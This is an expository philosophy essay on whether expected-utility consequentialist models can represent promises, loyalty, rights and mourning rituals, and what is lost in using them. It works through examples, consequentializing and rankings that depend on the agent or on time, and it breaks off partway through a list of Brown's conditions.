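# Can a consequentialist decision model capture loyalty, rights and ritual, and what is lost when it replaces older practices?

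## What the model is and what it is asked to replace

Consequentialism is a family of moral theories in which the rightness of an act depends only on its consequences. A consequentialist decision model uses decision theory to apply such a theory to choices with uncertain results. A person lists the acts open to her, predicts the possible results of each and how likely they are, scores those results, and picks the act with the highest average score, weighted by likelihood. Health services use versions of this procedure to choose between treatments, and some people use it to choose a charity or a career.

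People decide much of what they do for one another in older ways. They keep a promise because they gave it. They sit with a sick friend because he is their friend, and they bury a parent the way their parents buried theirs. Philosophers, psychologists and many amateurs have argued over whether the model could guide these decisions instead, and what would be lost if it did.

### How the model picks an act

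The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* builds the model from acts, states and outcomes. An act is something the person deciding can do. A state is a fact outside her control that affects the outcome. An outcome is what would result if she did a given act in a given state.

Suppose Maya has one free evening. Her friend Tom is in hospital, and she has overdue work. Tom sleeps through many evenings, so she puts the chance of finding him awake at 0.4. She gives each outcome a utility, a number showing how much she prefers it to the others. The numbers are invented.

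| Act | Tom is awake (0.4) | Tom is asleep (0.6) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit | They talk, the work is late: 10 | She leaves a note, the work is late: 2 | 5.2 |
| Stay at home | He has no company, the work is done: 0 | He misses nothing, the work is done: 6 | 3.6 |

The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability given the act:

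EU(act) = sum over outcomes of P(outcome, given the act) × U(outcome)

Visiting has an expected value of (0.4 × 10) + (0.6 × 2) = 5.2, and staying at home has one of (0.4 × 0) + (0.6 × 6) = 3.6, so Maya goes to the hospital.

A utility function is a set of numbers that reproduces a person's ranking of outcomes, but decisions under uncertainty also depend on the relative sizes of the gaps between the numbers. If the 2 in the table becomes 1 and the 6 becomes 9, Maya still ranks the four outcomes in the same order, but staying at home now scores higher than the visit, 5.4 to 4.6. Decision theorists infer these relative sizes from a person's choices between gambles. On Maya's first scale, the 6 means that she is indifferent between a quiet evening's work, with Tom asleep, and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of her best outcome and a 40 per cent chance of her worst. Adding the same amount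 to every score, or multiplying every score by the same positive number, changes the scale, as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit does, but doesn't change any decision.

The numbers need not measure happiness. The English utilitarians Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick used "utility" for pleasure or happiness, but most decision theorists now use it for preference. A preference can be unselfish, as when a parent is willing to die for a child. Yudkowsky and alexei write in *Expected utility agent* that utilities can reflect "selfishness, altruism, or paperclips".

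The word "outcome" also has a narrow and a broad sense. In the narrow sense, the outcome of Maya's visit is what the visit causes, such as Tom's better mood and a late piece of work. In the broad sense, it is everything that would be the case if she went, including the fact that she went, whether she had promised to, and her reason for going. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* says the broad sense is now standard among philosophers. The difference matters when, for example, somebody breaks a promise and no harm follows. Only the broad outcome includes the breach, so the person scoring that outcome can give it a lower score because of the breach.

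Expected utility theory is disputed even as an account of how to pursue ends one already has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) treats it as the prevailing account and lists four main challenges to it: infinite values, goods with no common measure, probabilities too vague for a single number, and aversion to risk. The second challenge is most serious for friendship and mourning, where people may refuse to name a price.

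### Consequentialism without utilitarianism

Utilitarianism is the best-known consequentialist theory, and critics often direct objections at it that they intend for consequentialism as a whole. It counts only welfare, meaning how well lives go for those who live them, and it gives everyone's welfare the same weight. Bentham defined welfare as pleasure and the absence of pain, while preference utilitarians define it as the satisfaction of preferences.

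The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* breaks the classic theory into eleven claims, most of them logically independent. A theorist can therefore hold that only consequences matter without holding that only pleasure matters. G. E. Moore counted beauty and knowledge as goods alongside pleasure, and other consequentialists have added friendship, fairness, or respect for rights. Even an absurd theory on which an act is right if it increases the number of goats in Texas would be consequentialist.

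So an objection to utilitarianism may not apply to the model. A classic utilitarian finds nothing wrong with breaking a promise if no one suffers pain or loses pleasure as a result, but another consequentialist may object because they count the breach itself, or the false belief it leaves behind, as bad. Some philosophers go much further and construct rankings of outcomes that reproduce the verdicts of rival theories, a method they call consequentializing.

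### Judging an act and choosing one

Most consequentialists offer a standard of rightness, an account of what makes an act right, rather than a decision procedure, the method a person uses to choose. This is their reply to an objection almost as old as utilitarianism, that nobody could add up all the consequences of every act for everyone, for all time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to golf, where the laws of physics govern the flight of the ball but a golfer need not calculate forces before she swings. Bentham did not expect people to run his calculus of pleasures before each moral judgement.

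Calculating consequences takes time, and people get it wrong. Where it leads to worse results than following a habit or a rule, a consequentialist standard counts against it. The philosopher Peter Railton, in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984), discusses a version of this called the "paradox of hedonism". Someone who makes his own happiness his only ultimate aim may shut himself out of relationships that are among the greatest sources of happiness, and may notice that people who care less about being happy are happier than he is.

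Calling this self-refuting, as opponents have, seems too strong. Investments are judged by total return, yet an investor may do best by buying an index fund and never trying to pick winners. A fairer worry is that a standard nobody consults has no practical use. Consequentialists answer that people can use it indirectly, to choose between procedures and revise them. Two-level theories extend this answer into a general account of moral thinking.

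The model in Maya's table is a decision procedure, and using it is separate from accepting consequentialism as a theory of what makes acts right. Maya could believe that consequences alone make acts right and still think it a mistake to draw up tables about Tom, or she could reject consequentialism and still use the model to choose a pension.

### Three practices

In *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955), the political philosopher John Rawls used "practice" to mean any activity structured by a system of rules that sets out roles, moves, penalties and defences. His examples were games and rituals, trials and parliaments, and he discussed promising and punishment at length. Here it is more useful to define a practice slightly more loosely, as a shared activity with its own rules, roles and standards. This definition includes mathematics and friendship. Friendship has no rulebook, but friends know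 what they may expect of each other and can tell when one of them has failed.

Three cases show what people may want from a practice that a table of scores could miss.

Abe's case concerns a right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy outlines the case, and some of the details here are invented. Abe has promised to lend Dora his van on Saturday. Bert and Carl have each promised to help someone across town, but they will not bother to go unless Abe drives them. If Abe breaks his promise, they will keep theirs, so one promise will be broken instead of two. Yet most people think Abe should keep his word to Dora, who has a right to the van that day. They accept what philosophers call a constraint, a rule against doing a kind of act even when doing it would prevent more acts of the same kind.

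The hospital visit concerns loyalty. The usual version of the example comes from a 1976 article by Michael Stocker, published in French as *La schizophrénie des théories éthiques contemporaines* (2008). A patient, bored after a long illness, warmly thanks a visitor, who sincerely explains that he came because it was his duty, or because he knew of nobody easier to cheer up. Stocker argued in the same article that friendship requires caring about the friend herself. Someone who values her only as a source of pleasure, or of good in general, would be equally well served by anyone else who supplied the same amount. Maya's table favoured the visit, but Tom might still be hurt to see the table.

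The last case is a hypothetical family's mourning ritual. When a parent dies, custom obliges the children to stop work for three months, wear plain clothes, give up meat, and pay for a burial that costs a year's savings. On a narrow count of results, the rite looks like a heavy loss. Followers of the Chinese thinker Mozi attacked lavish funerals on such grounds more than two thousand years ago. The mourners may defend the rite without appealing to its results, holding that they owe it to the dead or simply that this is how one mourns a parent.

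### Two questions

The model can represent what these practices protect if some utility function, over outcomes in the broad sense, can score them so that Dora's right, Tom's friendship and the debt to the dead have their proper place.

If the model can capture a practice, is anything still lost when people use the model instead? The answer depends on what happens to promising, friendship or mourning once the people taking part choose their acts by expected utility.

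A good answer to the question about scoring does not settle the question about use, as the example of Abe's van shows. Suppose Abe has an excellent utility function, which gives full weight to Dora's being able to plan and marks down a broken promise as severely as any moralist would want. On Monday he tells her she can have the van. But they both know that he will use the model to decide on Saturday morning, with whatever information he has by then. Dora has reserved a hired van, which she must cancel by Wednesday or pay for. If Abe had simply bound himself, she would cancel. Instead she has to guess what his probabilities and scores will be on Saturday, so she keeps the booking. On Saturday the calculation comes out in Dora's favour, and Abe turns up on time. He has done the right act, and his ranking had no flaw in it, but Dora has paid for a hired van that she did not need.

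How much she loses depends on how predictable Abe is. If he scores a breach so low that hardly anything could outweigh it, she can cancel almost as safely as before. But she would still be relying on estimates he makes on a day when he may want the van himself.

Rawls held that the point of promising is to give up the liberty to act on whatever seems best at the time, so that others can fix their plans in advance. The practice still allows some defences. Abe could plead that keeping his word would have had extremely severe consequences, but not merely that breaking it was best on the whole. A child who offered that second excuse would still need to be taught what a promise is.

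Adding to Abe's sums the harm that each broken promise does to general trust in promises may not repair the model. Rawls discusses a difficulty that the moral philosopher W. D. Ross raised for this approach. A son makes a promise to his dying father about the estate, and nobody else hears it. Breaking it could not damage anyone's trust in promises, yet the son seems just as bound to keep it.

Rawls meant this as a defence of utilitarianism. He argued that promising has excellent results partly because people who promise are not allowed to decide each case by its results. Similarly, someone might argue for changing the rules of chess to make the game more enjoyable, but a player cannot justify a move that way. A consequentialist can therefore count the money Dora spent on the hired van as a real cost, and can conclude that Abe should follow the practice of promising instead of using the model.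 But improving Abe's utility function will not eliminate that cost as long as he remains free to recalculate.

### Rationalists and effective altruists

Rationalists and effective altruists, two overlapping communities, have argued about these questions with unusual persistence because many of them try to live by something like the model. The rationalists gathered around LessWrong, a web forum that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, and try to reason better using probability theory, decision theory and research on bias. Effective altruists use evidence and calculation to find out how to do the most good, and many choose their donations or careers accordingly. Not everyone in either group is a consequentialist, but someone who has compared charities by lives saved per thousand dollars will find it hard not to judge the cost of a funeral the same way.

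The expected utility agent appeals to rationalists partly for mathematical reasons. Yudkowsky and alexei point to several theorems as a reason to take it seriously. In the simplest argument of this kind, a person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. She will pay a little for each swap, so after three swaps she has what she started with and less money. If consistent choice takes the form of maximizing some utility function, and a utility function can reflect any values at all, then a value that someone refuses to write into one starts to look confused.

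*Deontology for Consequentialists*, a LessWrong post, tries to explain to consequentialists how deontologists think. Deontologists hold that duties and rights can determine what is right regardless of the consequences. They may condemn a lie because of something already true when the liar speaks, such as an oath he swore or the listener's right to the truth. One commenter replied that deontology looked like "beginner's ethics", while admitting that this might be unfair. On this view, people who cannot calculate the results of their acts rely on stored rules that usually work, then mistake those rules for axioms.

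Rawls had described this picture of rules half a century earlier and named it the summary view. On this view, a rule is a summary of how past cases came out when people judged them by their results. If the summary view fits promising, friendship and mourning, then better predictions should make their rules unnecessary, and the model could replace them with little loss. Rawls thought the view did not fit practices, whose rules create the acts they govern. Without the rules of promising, Abe could tell Dora what he expected to do on Saturday, but he could not promise her that he would do it.

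## Deciding what would count as capturing a value

People who say that the model captures friendship or promising may be making a weak claim or a strong one. Four tests distinguish the possible claims, and each adds a requirement to those above it.

1. Verdicts: the model picks the same acts as the practice, in every possible case.
2. Reasons: it picks them for the same reasons.
3. Motives: a person who uses the model acts from the same motives as before.
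4. Reliance: other people can rely on that person as they did before.

Maya's table favoured visiting Tom in hospital, as most people would expect of a friend. It doesn't yet pass the verdicts test, because changing two of the scores was enough to make it favour staying at home. She can fix this by giving a very low score to any outcome in which she stays away without a good excuse. With enough corrections of this kind, the table will favour visiting whenever a good friend would go.

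If someone then asks Maya why she ought to go, she can answer that going has the highest expected score, whereas a friend would answer that Tom is ill and alone. The table passes the reasons test only if its scores are based on such facts in the right way, and philosophers disagree about what that way is.

The motives test concerns why Maya goes. Stocker's bored patient had a visitor who came out of duty rather than affection. If Maya goes because of the total, Tom is in much the same position. If she goes because she is fond of him, and did the sum only to check that she could spare the evening, he has less reason to complain.

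Maya can pass the other three tests and still fail on reliance, as Abe did with his van. Even if Maya's table is good and her affection is real, Tom's sister, who lives three hours away, cannot count on her for Thursday if Maya redoes the sum every afternoon.

### Twins with the same verdicts

The philosopher Jamie Dreier argues that every plausible moral theory has a consequentialist counterpart that agrees with it about which acts are right and wrong in every possible case. He calls this the Extensional Equivalence Thesis. If he is right, the model can always pass the verdicts test.

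The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains how to build the twin. Among the acts open to someone, the twin ranks the outcome of every act the original theory permits above the outcome of every act it forbids. If the original theory treats some acts as morally better than others, the twin ranks their outcomes higher by the same degree. It then applies the consequentialist rule that an act is right if no available alternative has a higher-ranked outcome. For a believer who thinks that God wills obedience to the Ten Commandments, the twin ranks outcomes in which she keeps the commandments above those in which she breaks one. Like her original theory, the twin makes lying wrong, but because of where the outcome ranks rather than because of God's will.

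This works because an outcome in the broad sense includes the act itself, so an outcome can rank low merely because it contains a lie. Campbell Brown has argued that the recipe doesn't work for some theories, including those that allow every available act to be wrong. A more practical limitation is that anyone who follows the recipe must already know the verdicts. Maya can't use it to find out whether friendship requires her to miss a deadline, because she must settle that before ranking the outcomes.

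Expected utility also requires more than a ranking, because it depends on the size of the gaps between scores. Martin Peterson's *The Asymmetry Argument* (2008) tried to supply suitable numbers. An earlier proof had assigned every outcome a real number, and Peterson objected that many non-consequentialists would reject this. Someone who thinks that violating a right is infinitely worse than respecting it cannot score both with real numbers.

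Peterson started from moral uncertainty instead. Suppose a man believes that he must never break a promise, and is fairly sure that he promised a librarian to return a book today. He might put the probability that he ought to return it at 0.99. Peterson then borrowed an axiom from the psychologist Duncan Luce. In its moral version, the probability that an act is the best in a large set equals the probability that it is the best in a smaller set, multiplied by the probability that the best act in the large set belongs to the smaller one. If a person's probabilities obey this axiom, there is a positive number u for each act such that:

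P(f is the best act in set A) = u(f) / sum of u(g) over all acts g in A

Suppose Maya thinks the probability of being the best act is 0.6 for visiting, 0.3 for phoning and 0.1 for staying at her desk. The scores 6, 3 and 1 reproduce these probabilities. If she could only visit or phone, the formula would give visiting a probability of 6/9, or two thirds. The probability that the best of the three acts is either visiting or phoning is 0.9, and two thirds of 0.9 is 0.6, as the axiom requires.

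These scores measure how confident Maya is that an act is best, not how much better it is. A man who is 99 per cent sure that he should return a library book and 99 per cent sure that he should not fire a gun gets a ratio of 99 to 1 in both cases. The scores in Maya's original table had to reflect how much was at stake, which Peterson's numbers cannot do.

*A Royal Road to Consequentialism?* (Peterson, 2010) again defended the claim that a consequentialist can build a twin for every moral theory. *Cost-benefit analysis and non-utilitarian ethics* (Lowry and Peterson, 2012) applied a similar idea to public decisions. It argued that cost-benefit analysis can respect a wide range of moral rights, including absolute ones, if analysts filter its inputs or outputs.

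### The asymmetry argument

The LessWrong writer lukeprog saw Peterson's result as support for consequentialism. In *(Almost) every moral theory can be represented by a utility function*, he quoted what Peterson calls the asymmetry argument, which holds that consequentialists can account for rights, duties and virtues, but that theories based on any of these cannot account for the fundamental importance of consequences. The argument's conclusion is that it would be preferable to become a consequentialist, and "virtually impossible not to be" one. But Peterson himself accepted that his proof implies nothing about what anyone ought to do, and thought its value lay in helping moral theorists state their disagreements precisely.

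It is very easy to find a utility function that fits an agent's behavior, because the function can assign 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else. Grace (2021), discussing an argument about AI systems, points out that even a creature twitching on the ground maximizes a function of this kind. A commenter under lukeprog's post called this sort of result "as true as it is irrelevant". If Maya visits Tom, the function assigns 1 to the visit, and if she forgets him and watches television, it assigns 1 to that instead. It fits a loyal friend and a faithless one equally well, so its fit is no evidence that it has captured friendship.

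A consequentialist twin is less empty because it matches a theory's verdicts rather than a person's behaviour, so Maya can fail to do what it requires. But whoever builds either function chooses the numbers to fit an answer he already has. A utility function becomes informative when someone decides beforehand what may affect the scores. Classic utilitarians count only welfare, so critics can find cases in which their theory seems to go wrong. If theorists relax that restriction until every practice fits, the fit no longer counts in consequentialism's favour.

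The asymmetry also disappears when non-consequentialists use the same trick. On one reading of Immanuel Kant's ethics, an act is right because it shows proper respect for humanity. If we also assume that an act shows this respect if and only if it maximizes pleasure, we get a Kantian theory with the same verdicts as classic utilitarianism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a theologian can likewise turn Kant's theory into a form of obedience to God by assuming that God wills whatever shows respect for humanity. The LessWrong commenters gave a shorter example, the single deontological rule "Always choose the act that maximizes utility."

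Peterson had denied that consequentialist theories can be recast as theories of rights, duty or virtue. Many consequentialists think that a large enough good can outweigh any evil, so killing a friend might be right if it saved many other people. Standard theories of rights, duty or virtue imply that killing the friend would always be wrong. This shows only that the standard theories disagree with consequentialism, and Peterson's own twins are not standard forms of consequentialism either. If a consequentialist may rank outcomes in whatever way gives the verdicts he needs, a Kantian may interpret respect just as freely.

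### Three reasons to build a twin

Philosophers construct consequentialist counterparts to non-consequentialist theories for three different purposes. S. Andrew Schroeder argued in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* (2017) that none of these purposes gives a committed non-consequentialist a reason to change her mind.

Douglas Portmore wants to improve on utilitarianism. He finds it compelling that it is always permissible to bring about the best outcome, but he rejects many of the verdicts utilitarians draw from this idea. He proposes a consequentialist twin of common-sense morality to keep the idea and avoid the verdicts. Schroeder replies that people often hold non-consequentialist theories because they find the explanations convincing, and the twin replaces those explanations. Frances Kamm, for instance, bases constraints on each person's inviolability, a status that no one's actions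 can create or remove. A consequentialist can score violations as bad, but doing so does not recognise that status. Each side has to weigh one intuition against another, so Schroeder thinks Portmore's proposal can be no more than a "helpful suggestion".

An older objection is that the twin gets the explanation backwards. W. D. Ross argued that if broken promises are bad, they are bad because breaking a promise is wrong, so their badness cannot be what makes it wrong. Defenders of Portmore's view have a good answer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains using a duty to respect persons. Applied to the hospital visit, the answer is that Maya owes something to Tom because he is her friend. She therefore ought to prefer the outcome in which she visits him, and this preference makes the visit right. This explanation starts with Tom, as a friend's would, but it still relies on a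 ranking of outcomes, which few friends would recognise as part of their reason for going.

Dreier, by contrast, wants to show that the distinction between consequentialist and non-consequentialist theories is empty. He thinks a theory and its twin differ only as 100 degrees Celsius differs from 212 degrees Fahrenheit. He suspects that people's only idea of a good outcome is of one they should choose. On this view, a theory that passes the verdicts test needs no further test of its reasons.

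Schroeder answers with a theory that Robert Nozick imagined, in which people must maximize the happiness of all living beings but may never use or sacrifice a human being for the benefit of others. Happiness comes in degrees, and a gain for one creature can make up for a loss to another, whereas the ban only divides acts into permitted and forbidden. Someone who holds this theory therefore has a good reason to call happiness "good" and treat the ban as something else. She can then say that a doctor who secretly vaccinates children against their parents' wishes brings about a better result but still acts wrongly. In the twin's single ranking, the doctor's act falls below every permitted alternative, alongside failings like giving slightly too little to charity.

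Two theories can also agree about every act while committing their holders to different things. A believer who thinks that God wills whatever maximizes pleasure agrees with a utilitarian on every case. But if she became convinced that God willed the torture of children, she would have to call it right, and the utilitarian would not.

Schroeder points out that Portmore and Dreier can't both be right. If a theory and its twin are the same theory, the twin can't be more attractive.

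Other philosophers build twins purely as tools. Seth Lazar uses one to apply decision theory to a theory of duties and work out what those duties require when people are unsure what their acts will lead to. He can do this without believing that the twin explains anything. Colyvan, Cox and Steele, who modelled duty and virtue in a similar way, admit that their models "either misrepresent or make opaque" the justifications that people who hold those theories would give.

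Schroeder finds Lazar's limited use promising, but he thinks the format can distort the theories people put into it, for example by making ordinary moral ideas look needlessly complicated. Peterson argued in his published paper that representing every theory requires hyperreal numbers, which include infinitely large quantities.

Schroeder's best evidence comes from health economics. In 1996 Christopher Murray discussed how to construct the disability-adjusted life year, a measure of population health that economists use to compare the cost-effectiveness of treatments. He cited much evidence that most people care how health gains are shared out, but he left this concern out of the measure because the evidence conflicted and the basis for the concern was contentious. Economists know how to include it but rarely do, because they default to the simplest calculation and wait for a consensus before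 changing it. Officials then rely on the results, often without knowing what the analysts left out.

### Recording why someone values a thing

Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025) raises a related problem in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, which discusses how AI systems might learn what people value. In his example, Miriam gets a flu vaccination because she wants to avoid flu. A utility function can represent how much she values being vaccinated and how much she values being free of flu, but not that she values vaccination because it helps her avoid flu. A system that inferred her values from her behaviour might conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself.

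De Font-Reaulx proposes adding a causal model, a network of arrows representing what Miriam thinks causes what. The value of the vaccination is then its value in itself plus the difference it makes to other things she values. Suppose, with invented numbers, that flu is worth −100 to her, no flu is worth 0, and she thinks the vaccine cuts her risk from 10 per cent to 4 per cent. If she sees no value in the vaccination itself, it is worth (0.04 × −100) − (0.10 × −100) = 6. If she learns that she is already immune, its value falls to 0, because in the model it no longer changes her risk of flu.

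The complaint about utility functions is slightly too strong. If Miriam scored complete outcomes, every one with flu would get −100 and every one without it 0, whether or not she had been to the clinic. Anyone who saw all the scores could work out that she wants the vaccine only as a means. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) allow for something like this in *Full-Stack Alignment*, where they write that utility functions have no room for justifications "without impractically large state spaces", meaning too many separate outcomes to score in practice.

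Their examples also show what a causal model would miss. Someone may value honesty because it enables trust, and an arrow from honesty to trust can record that. But someone may also value family as part of a flourishing life, which isn't a causal relation. Similarly, people who bow in greeting are expressing respect, not using the bow to produce it. Maya's visit may cheer Tom up, which an arrow can record, but visiting a sick friend is also part of being a friend. A modeller could add another kind of link for "is part of", but then the links would contain most of the account of friendship, and the utility function would only calculate totals.

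Some reasons for an act don't depend on its causing a further good or being part of one. In *Deontology for Consequentialists*, Alicorn argues on these grounds that deontology is not consequentialism in disguise. To build what she calls a theory's "consequentialist doppelganger", you ask what the world would look like if you followed the theory, then act to bring that world about. The doppelganger agrees with the original theory about every act, but Alicorn thinks this proves little. Suppose that every animal with kidneys has a spine, and vice versa. A biologist who defined "animal with kidneys" as "animal with a spine" would get the meaning wrong, even though the definition would pick out the right animals.

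Her main example is lying. A consequentialist may hear "lying is wrong" as a claim that true beliefs are valuable and that lies tend to reduce them. He will then have to lie to give true beliefs to a listener who believes the opposite of whatever people say. A deontologist thinking of her oath or the listener's rights may not care what this listener ends up believing.

The two may also judge other people differently. Suppose a visitor brings an infection into Tom's ward. For the consequentialist, the harm to the patients is enough to make the visit wrong. Alicorn's deontologist would also ask whether the visitor knew or should have known that she was infectious.

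Under lukeprog's post, commenters argued about whether Peterson's construction is a doppelganger in Alicorn's sense. One said it was not, because Peterson writes the deontologist's own concerns into the outcome, giving a low score to any outcome in which the agent has just lied or broken a promise. Another saw no important difference. Peterson's version does have the advantage of showing which feature of the act lowers the score. But a lie could get the same low score either because the listener has a right to the truth or because lying is on what Alicorn calls a "magical list" of things not to do. The listener has a special complaint, that the liar has wronged him, only if the reason is his right to the truth.

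## Writing a right into the ranking of outcomes

Abe has promised to let Dora have the van. If he broke that promise and used the van to drive Bert and Carl across town, they would keep their own promises, but most people think he should still let Dora have it. To get the same answer from the model, someone has to build Dora's right into the ranking of outcomes, one step at a time.

### Scoring the breach

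The first step is to count the breach itself as part of the outcome. Suppose the three promises are equally serious and their practical effects cancel out. A ranking of effects alone would leave Abe free to keep his word or break it. But in the broad sense of "outcome", the outcome of taking back the van includes the fact that Abe broke his word, and a modeller can score that fact separately.

If every broken promise scores −10, no matter who breaks it, the outcome in which Abe keeps his promise scores −20, because Bert and Carl then break theirs. The outcome in which he breaks it scores −10, so the model ranks it higher. A harsher penalty doesn't change the ranking, because at −1,000 per broken promise the scores would be −2,000 and −1,000.

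Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, quotes Robert Nozick's name for this approach, a "utilitarianism of rights". It maximizes respect for rights instead of happiness, and it still requires violating one person's right whenever that protects more rights elsewhere. Nozick thought that rights are side constraints, which limit what a person may do in pursuit of any goal, including reducing rights violations.

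His reason was that nobody may use a person for other people's ends without her consent, because hers is the only life she has. In *Consequentializing Agent-Centered Restrictions*, Portmore illustrates this with a case in which giving Juan a severe ten-minute headache would spare five other people a mild one each. Even if the five mild headaches add up to as much pain as Juan's, only Juan would suffer that much.

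Yet constraints look paradoxical. If broken promises are bad, two are worse than one, and two will be broken if Abe keeps his. The philosopher Philippa Foot traced the appeal of consequentialism to a "rather simple thought", that nobody should ever want things to go worse when they could go better. She tried to dispel it by arguing that people have no idea of a best outcome independent of justice. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports her view, the best outcome is the one benevolence would most favour among the outcomes of acts that justice permits. If justice forbids Abe to let Dora down, the outcome in which he does so cannot be the best one, even though fewer promises are broken.

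### Counting one's own breaches for more

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen kept the ranking of outcomes but let it differ between people. Abe can then give his own breaches triple weight. Breaking his promise scores −30 and letting Bert and Carl break theirs scores −20, so he keeps his promise. Any multiplier above two would give the same result.

Defenders of the multiplier usually argue that people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves, a view the philosopher Bernard Williams supported on other grounds. Jamie Dreier answers Foot's simple thought in a similar way. It seems fitting for him to prefer his own children's safety to that of yours, and for you to prefer the reverse, even though neither outcome is better from a neutral point of view.

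In *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, Howard sets out a proof by Mark Schroeder that, given one plausible assumption, no ranking of outcomes that is the same for everyone can capture a constraint. Schroeder's example involves killings, but it works for promises too. Suppose that each of Abe, Bert and Carl could stop the other two from breaking their promises by breaking his own, and that a constraint forbids each of them from doing so. Assume also that an extra breach always makes an outcome worse.

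- Abe must not break his promise to stop the others, so "Bert and Carl break theirs" ranks above "only Abe breaks his". That in turn ranks above "Abe and Carl break theirs", which adds a breach.
- Bert must not do so either, so "Abe and Carl break theirs" ranks above "only Bert breaks his". That ranks above "Bert and Carl break theirs".

The first line puts Bert and Carl's breaches above Abe and Carl's, and the second puts them below, so no single ranking can satisfy both. Emet (2010), in *Agent-Relative Restrictions and Agent-Relative Value*, mentions that one could avoid this conflict by treating each violation as infinitely bad, so that an extra one adds nothing. But then a million killings would be no worse than one, and someone who could prevent two killings by committing one would have no reason to prefer either option.

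### How many breaches, and when

Sen's kind of ranking solves the original case, but the multiplier of three has other consequences.

| What Abe's breach would prevent | Score if he breaks his promise | Score if he keeps it | The model picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two breaches by other people | −30 | −20 | Keep |
| Three breaches by other people | −30 | −30 | Either |
| Four breaches by other people | −30 | −40 | Break |
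| Two later breaches of his own | −30 | −60 | Break |

Nozick's side constraint would forbid the breach in every row. A modeller can get the same result in the third row by raising the multiplier, but that only moves the limit. To remove the limit, the modeller must give Abe's breach a penalty that no number of other breaches can outweigh. If the penalty also outweighs everything else, Abe may not take back the van even to drive an injured neighbour to hospital.

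Portmore thinks the ranking's limit is a strength. In his view, someone who has promised to help a friend move house may break the promise to save a stranger's limb, or to stop a thousand other people from breaking equally serious promises. A defender of side constraints can allow this too, by banning only breaches that achieve less than a stated amount of good. Somebody still has to decide where the limit lies, because neither theory supplies the figure.

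The last row of the table is a different problem, because all three breaches are Abe's and the multiplier applies to each. If he still ought to keep Saturday's promise, the ranking must depend on time as well as on the person. Abe might count a breach he is about to commit at −90 and each later one at −30. On Saturday he would then compare −90 with −60 and keep his word to Dora.

This has the awkward side effect of reversing Abe's preference during the week, although he learns nothing new. On the Monday before, all three breaches are in the future and score −30 each, so he prefers one breach on Saturday to two the week after. On Saturday he prefers the two later breaches.

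It is also doubtful that promises need such a ranking. Portmore borrows a case from Lopez and colleagues in which Joe has promised to help Mark, Bill and Frank move house in the same week, but can only help either Mark or both Bill and Frank. Most people would say that he should let Mark down. But if breaking his promise to Mark would only enable David to keep his own promises to Bill and Frank, Joe should help Mark. The simple multiplier gets both cases right. It scores Joe's breaking his promise to Mark at −30, against −60 if Joe breaks the other two promises himself and −20 if David breaks his. The heavier penalty for present breaches gets the first case wrong if Mark moves first.

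Abe's position may differ from Joe's, because Abe may be able to keep all three of his promises and merely expect that he won't. If so, he could keep his promise to Dora and the later promises as well, which is better than either option in the table.

Killing seems to give stronger support to a time-relative ranking. In a case from Frances Kamm, a man has planted a bomb that will kill five people unless he shoots a sixth and puts the body over it. A ranking that counts his own killings, whenever they happen, favours shooting, but nearly everyone thinks he must not shoot. Portmore replies that the ranking should penalize treating a person as a mere means rather than causing a death. The man already treated the five that way when he planted the bomb, and he cannot undo that. Shooting the sixth person would add another offence. If this is right, a modeller can avoid a time-relative ranking by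 choosing more carefully which feature of the act to penalize.

### Room for generosity

If the model has a single ranking of outcomes, people must always choose the act whose outcome ranks highest. Suppose Abe hasn't promised the van to anyone for Sunday, and a day's use is worth 6 to him and 4 to Dora. If the ranking adds up everyone's welfare, it would be wrong for him to lend it to her. Yet it is common sense that he may be generous if he likes.

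Theodore Sider's solution was to use two rankings, one by everyone's welfare and the other by the welfare of everyone except the agent. An act is permissible unless some alternative ranks higher on both. Keeping the van ranks higher on the first, by 6 to 4, and lending it ranks higher on the second, by 4 to 0, so Abe may do either.

If the van is worth 10 to Dora, however, lending it comes first on both rankings, so Abe has to lend it. Most people would think he is still entitled to use his own van. A variant called Schefflerian utilitarianism changes the first ranking so that the agent's own welfare counts ten times. Keeping the van then comes first on that ranking, by 60 to 10, while lending it comes first on the other, so Abe is again free to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the factor of ten arbitrary, and using two rankings seems ad hoc if the only purpose is to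 avoid unwelcome verdicts.

If this is combined with Abe's promise, the penalty for breaking the promise must appear in both rankings. Otherwise, driving Bert and Carl could come top in the ranking without the penalty, and breaking the promise to Dora would become permissible.

### The general recipe

Brown quotes Dreier's summary of the method, which is to take the features of an act that are relevant under a theory and "build them into the consequences". As Abe's case shows, the modeller must still decide which feature to penalize, whether the penalty depends on who acts and when, how large it is, and how many rankings to use.

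Portmore tries to limit this freedom. He asks separately what a person ought to prefer and what she ought to do, then adjusts both answers until they fit together. For example, a theory may require a mother to turn in her daughter to the police, while it seems that she ought to prefer the outcome in which she does not. Portmore would then revise one of these judgements, even if the resulting theory no longer matched the original in every case. His ranking can therefore be mistaken, which makes it more informative than one that copies a list of verdicts.

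He also argues that a ranking handles borderline promises better than a ban on breaking promises does. In his example, Lupe tells people at a party that she will vote for a certain candidate, and there is no fact of the matter about whether her words amount to a promise. The ban does not settle whether she may vote for someone else. A ranking can include the aim of making it clearly true that she has broken no promise, and weigh it against the good that a better candidate would do.

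### Theories that no ranking fits

Brown proved that some theories resist the recipe. He counts a theory as consequentialist if there is exactly one complete ranking of possible worlds such that, in every choice, the right acts are the ones whose outcomes come top. This is possible if and only if the theory meets three conditions:

- Agent neutrality: people who face the same options have the same right acts.
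- No dilemmas: every choice includes at least one right act.
- Dominance: if one option is right and another is wrong in the same choice, the second is never right when the first is available.

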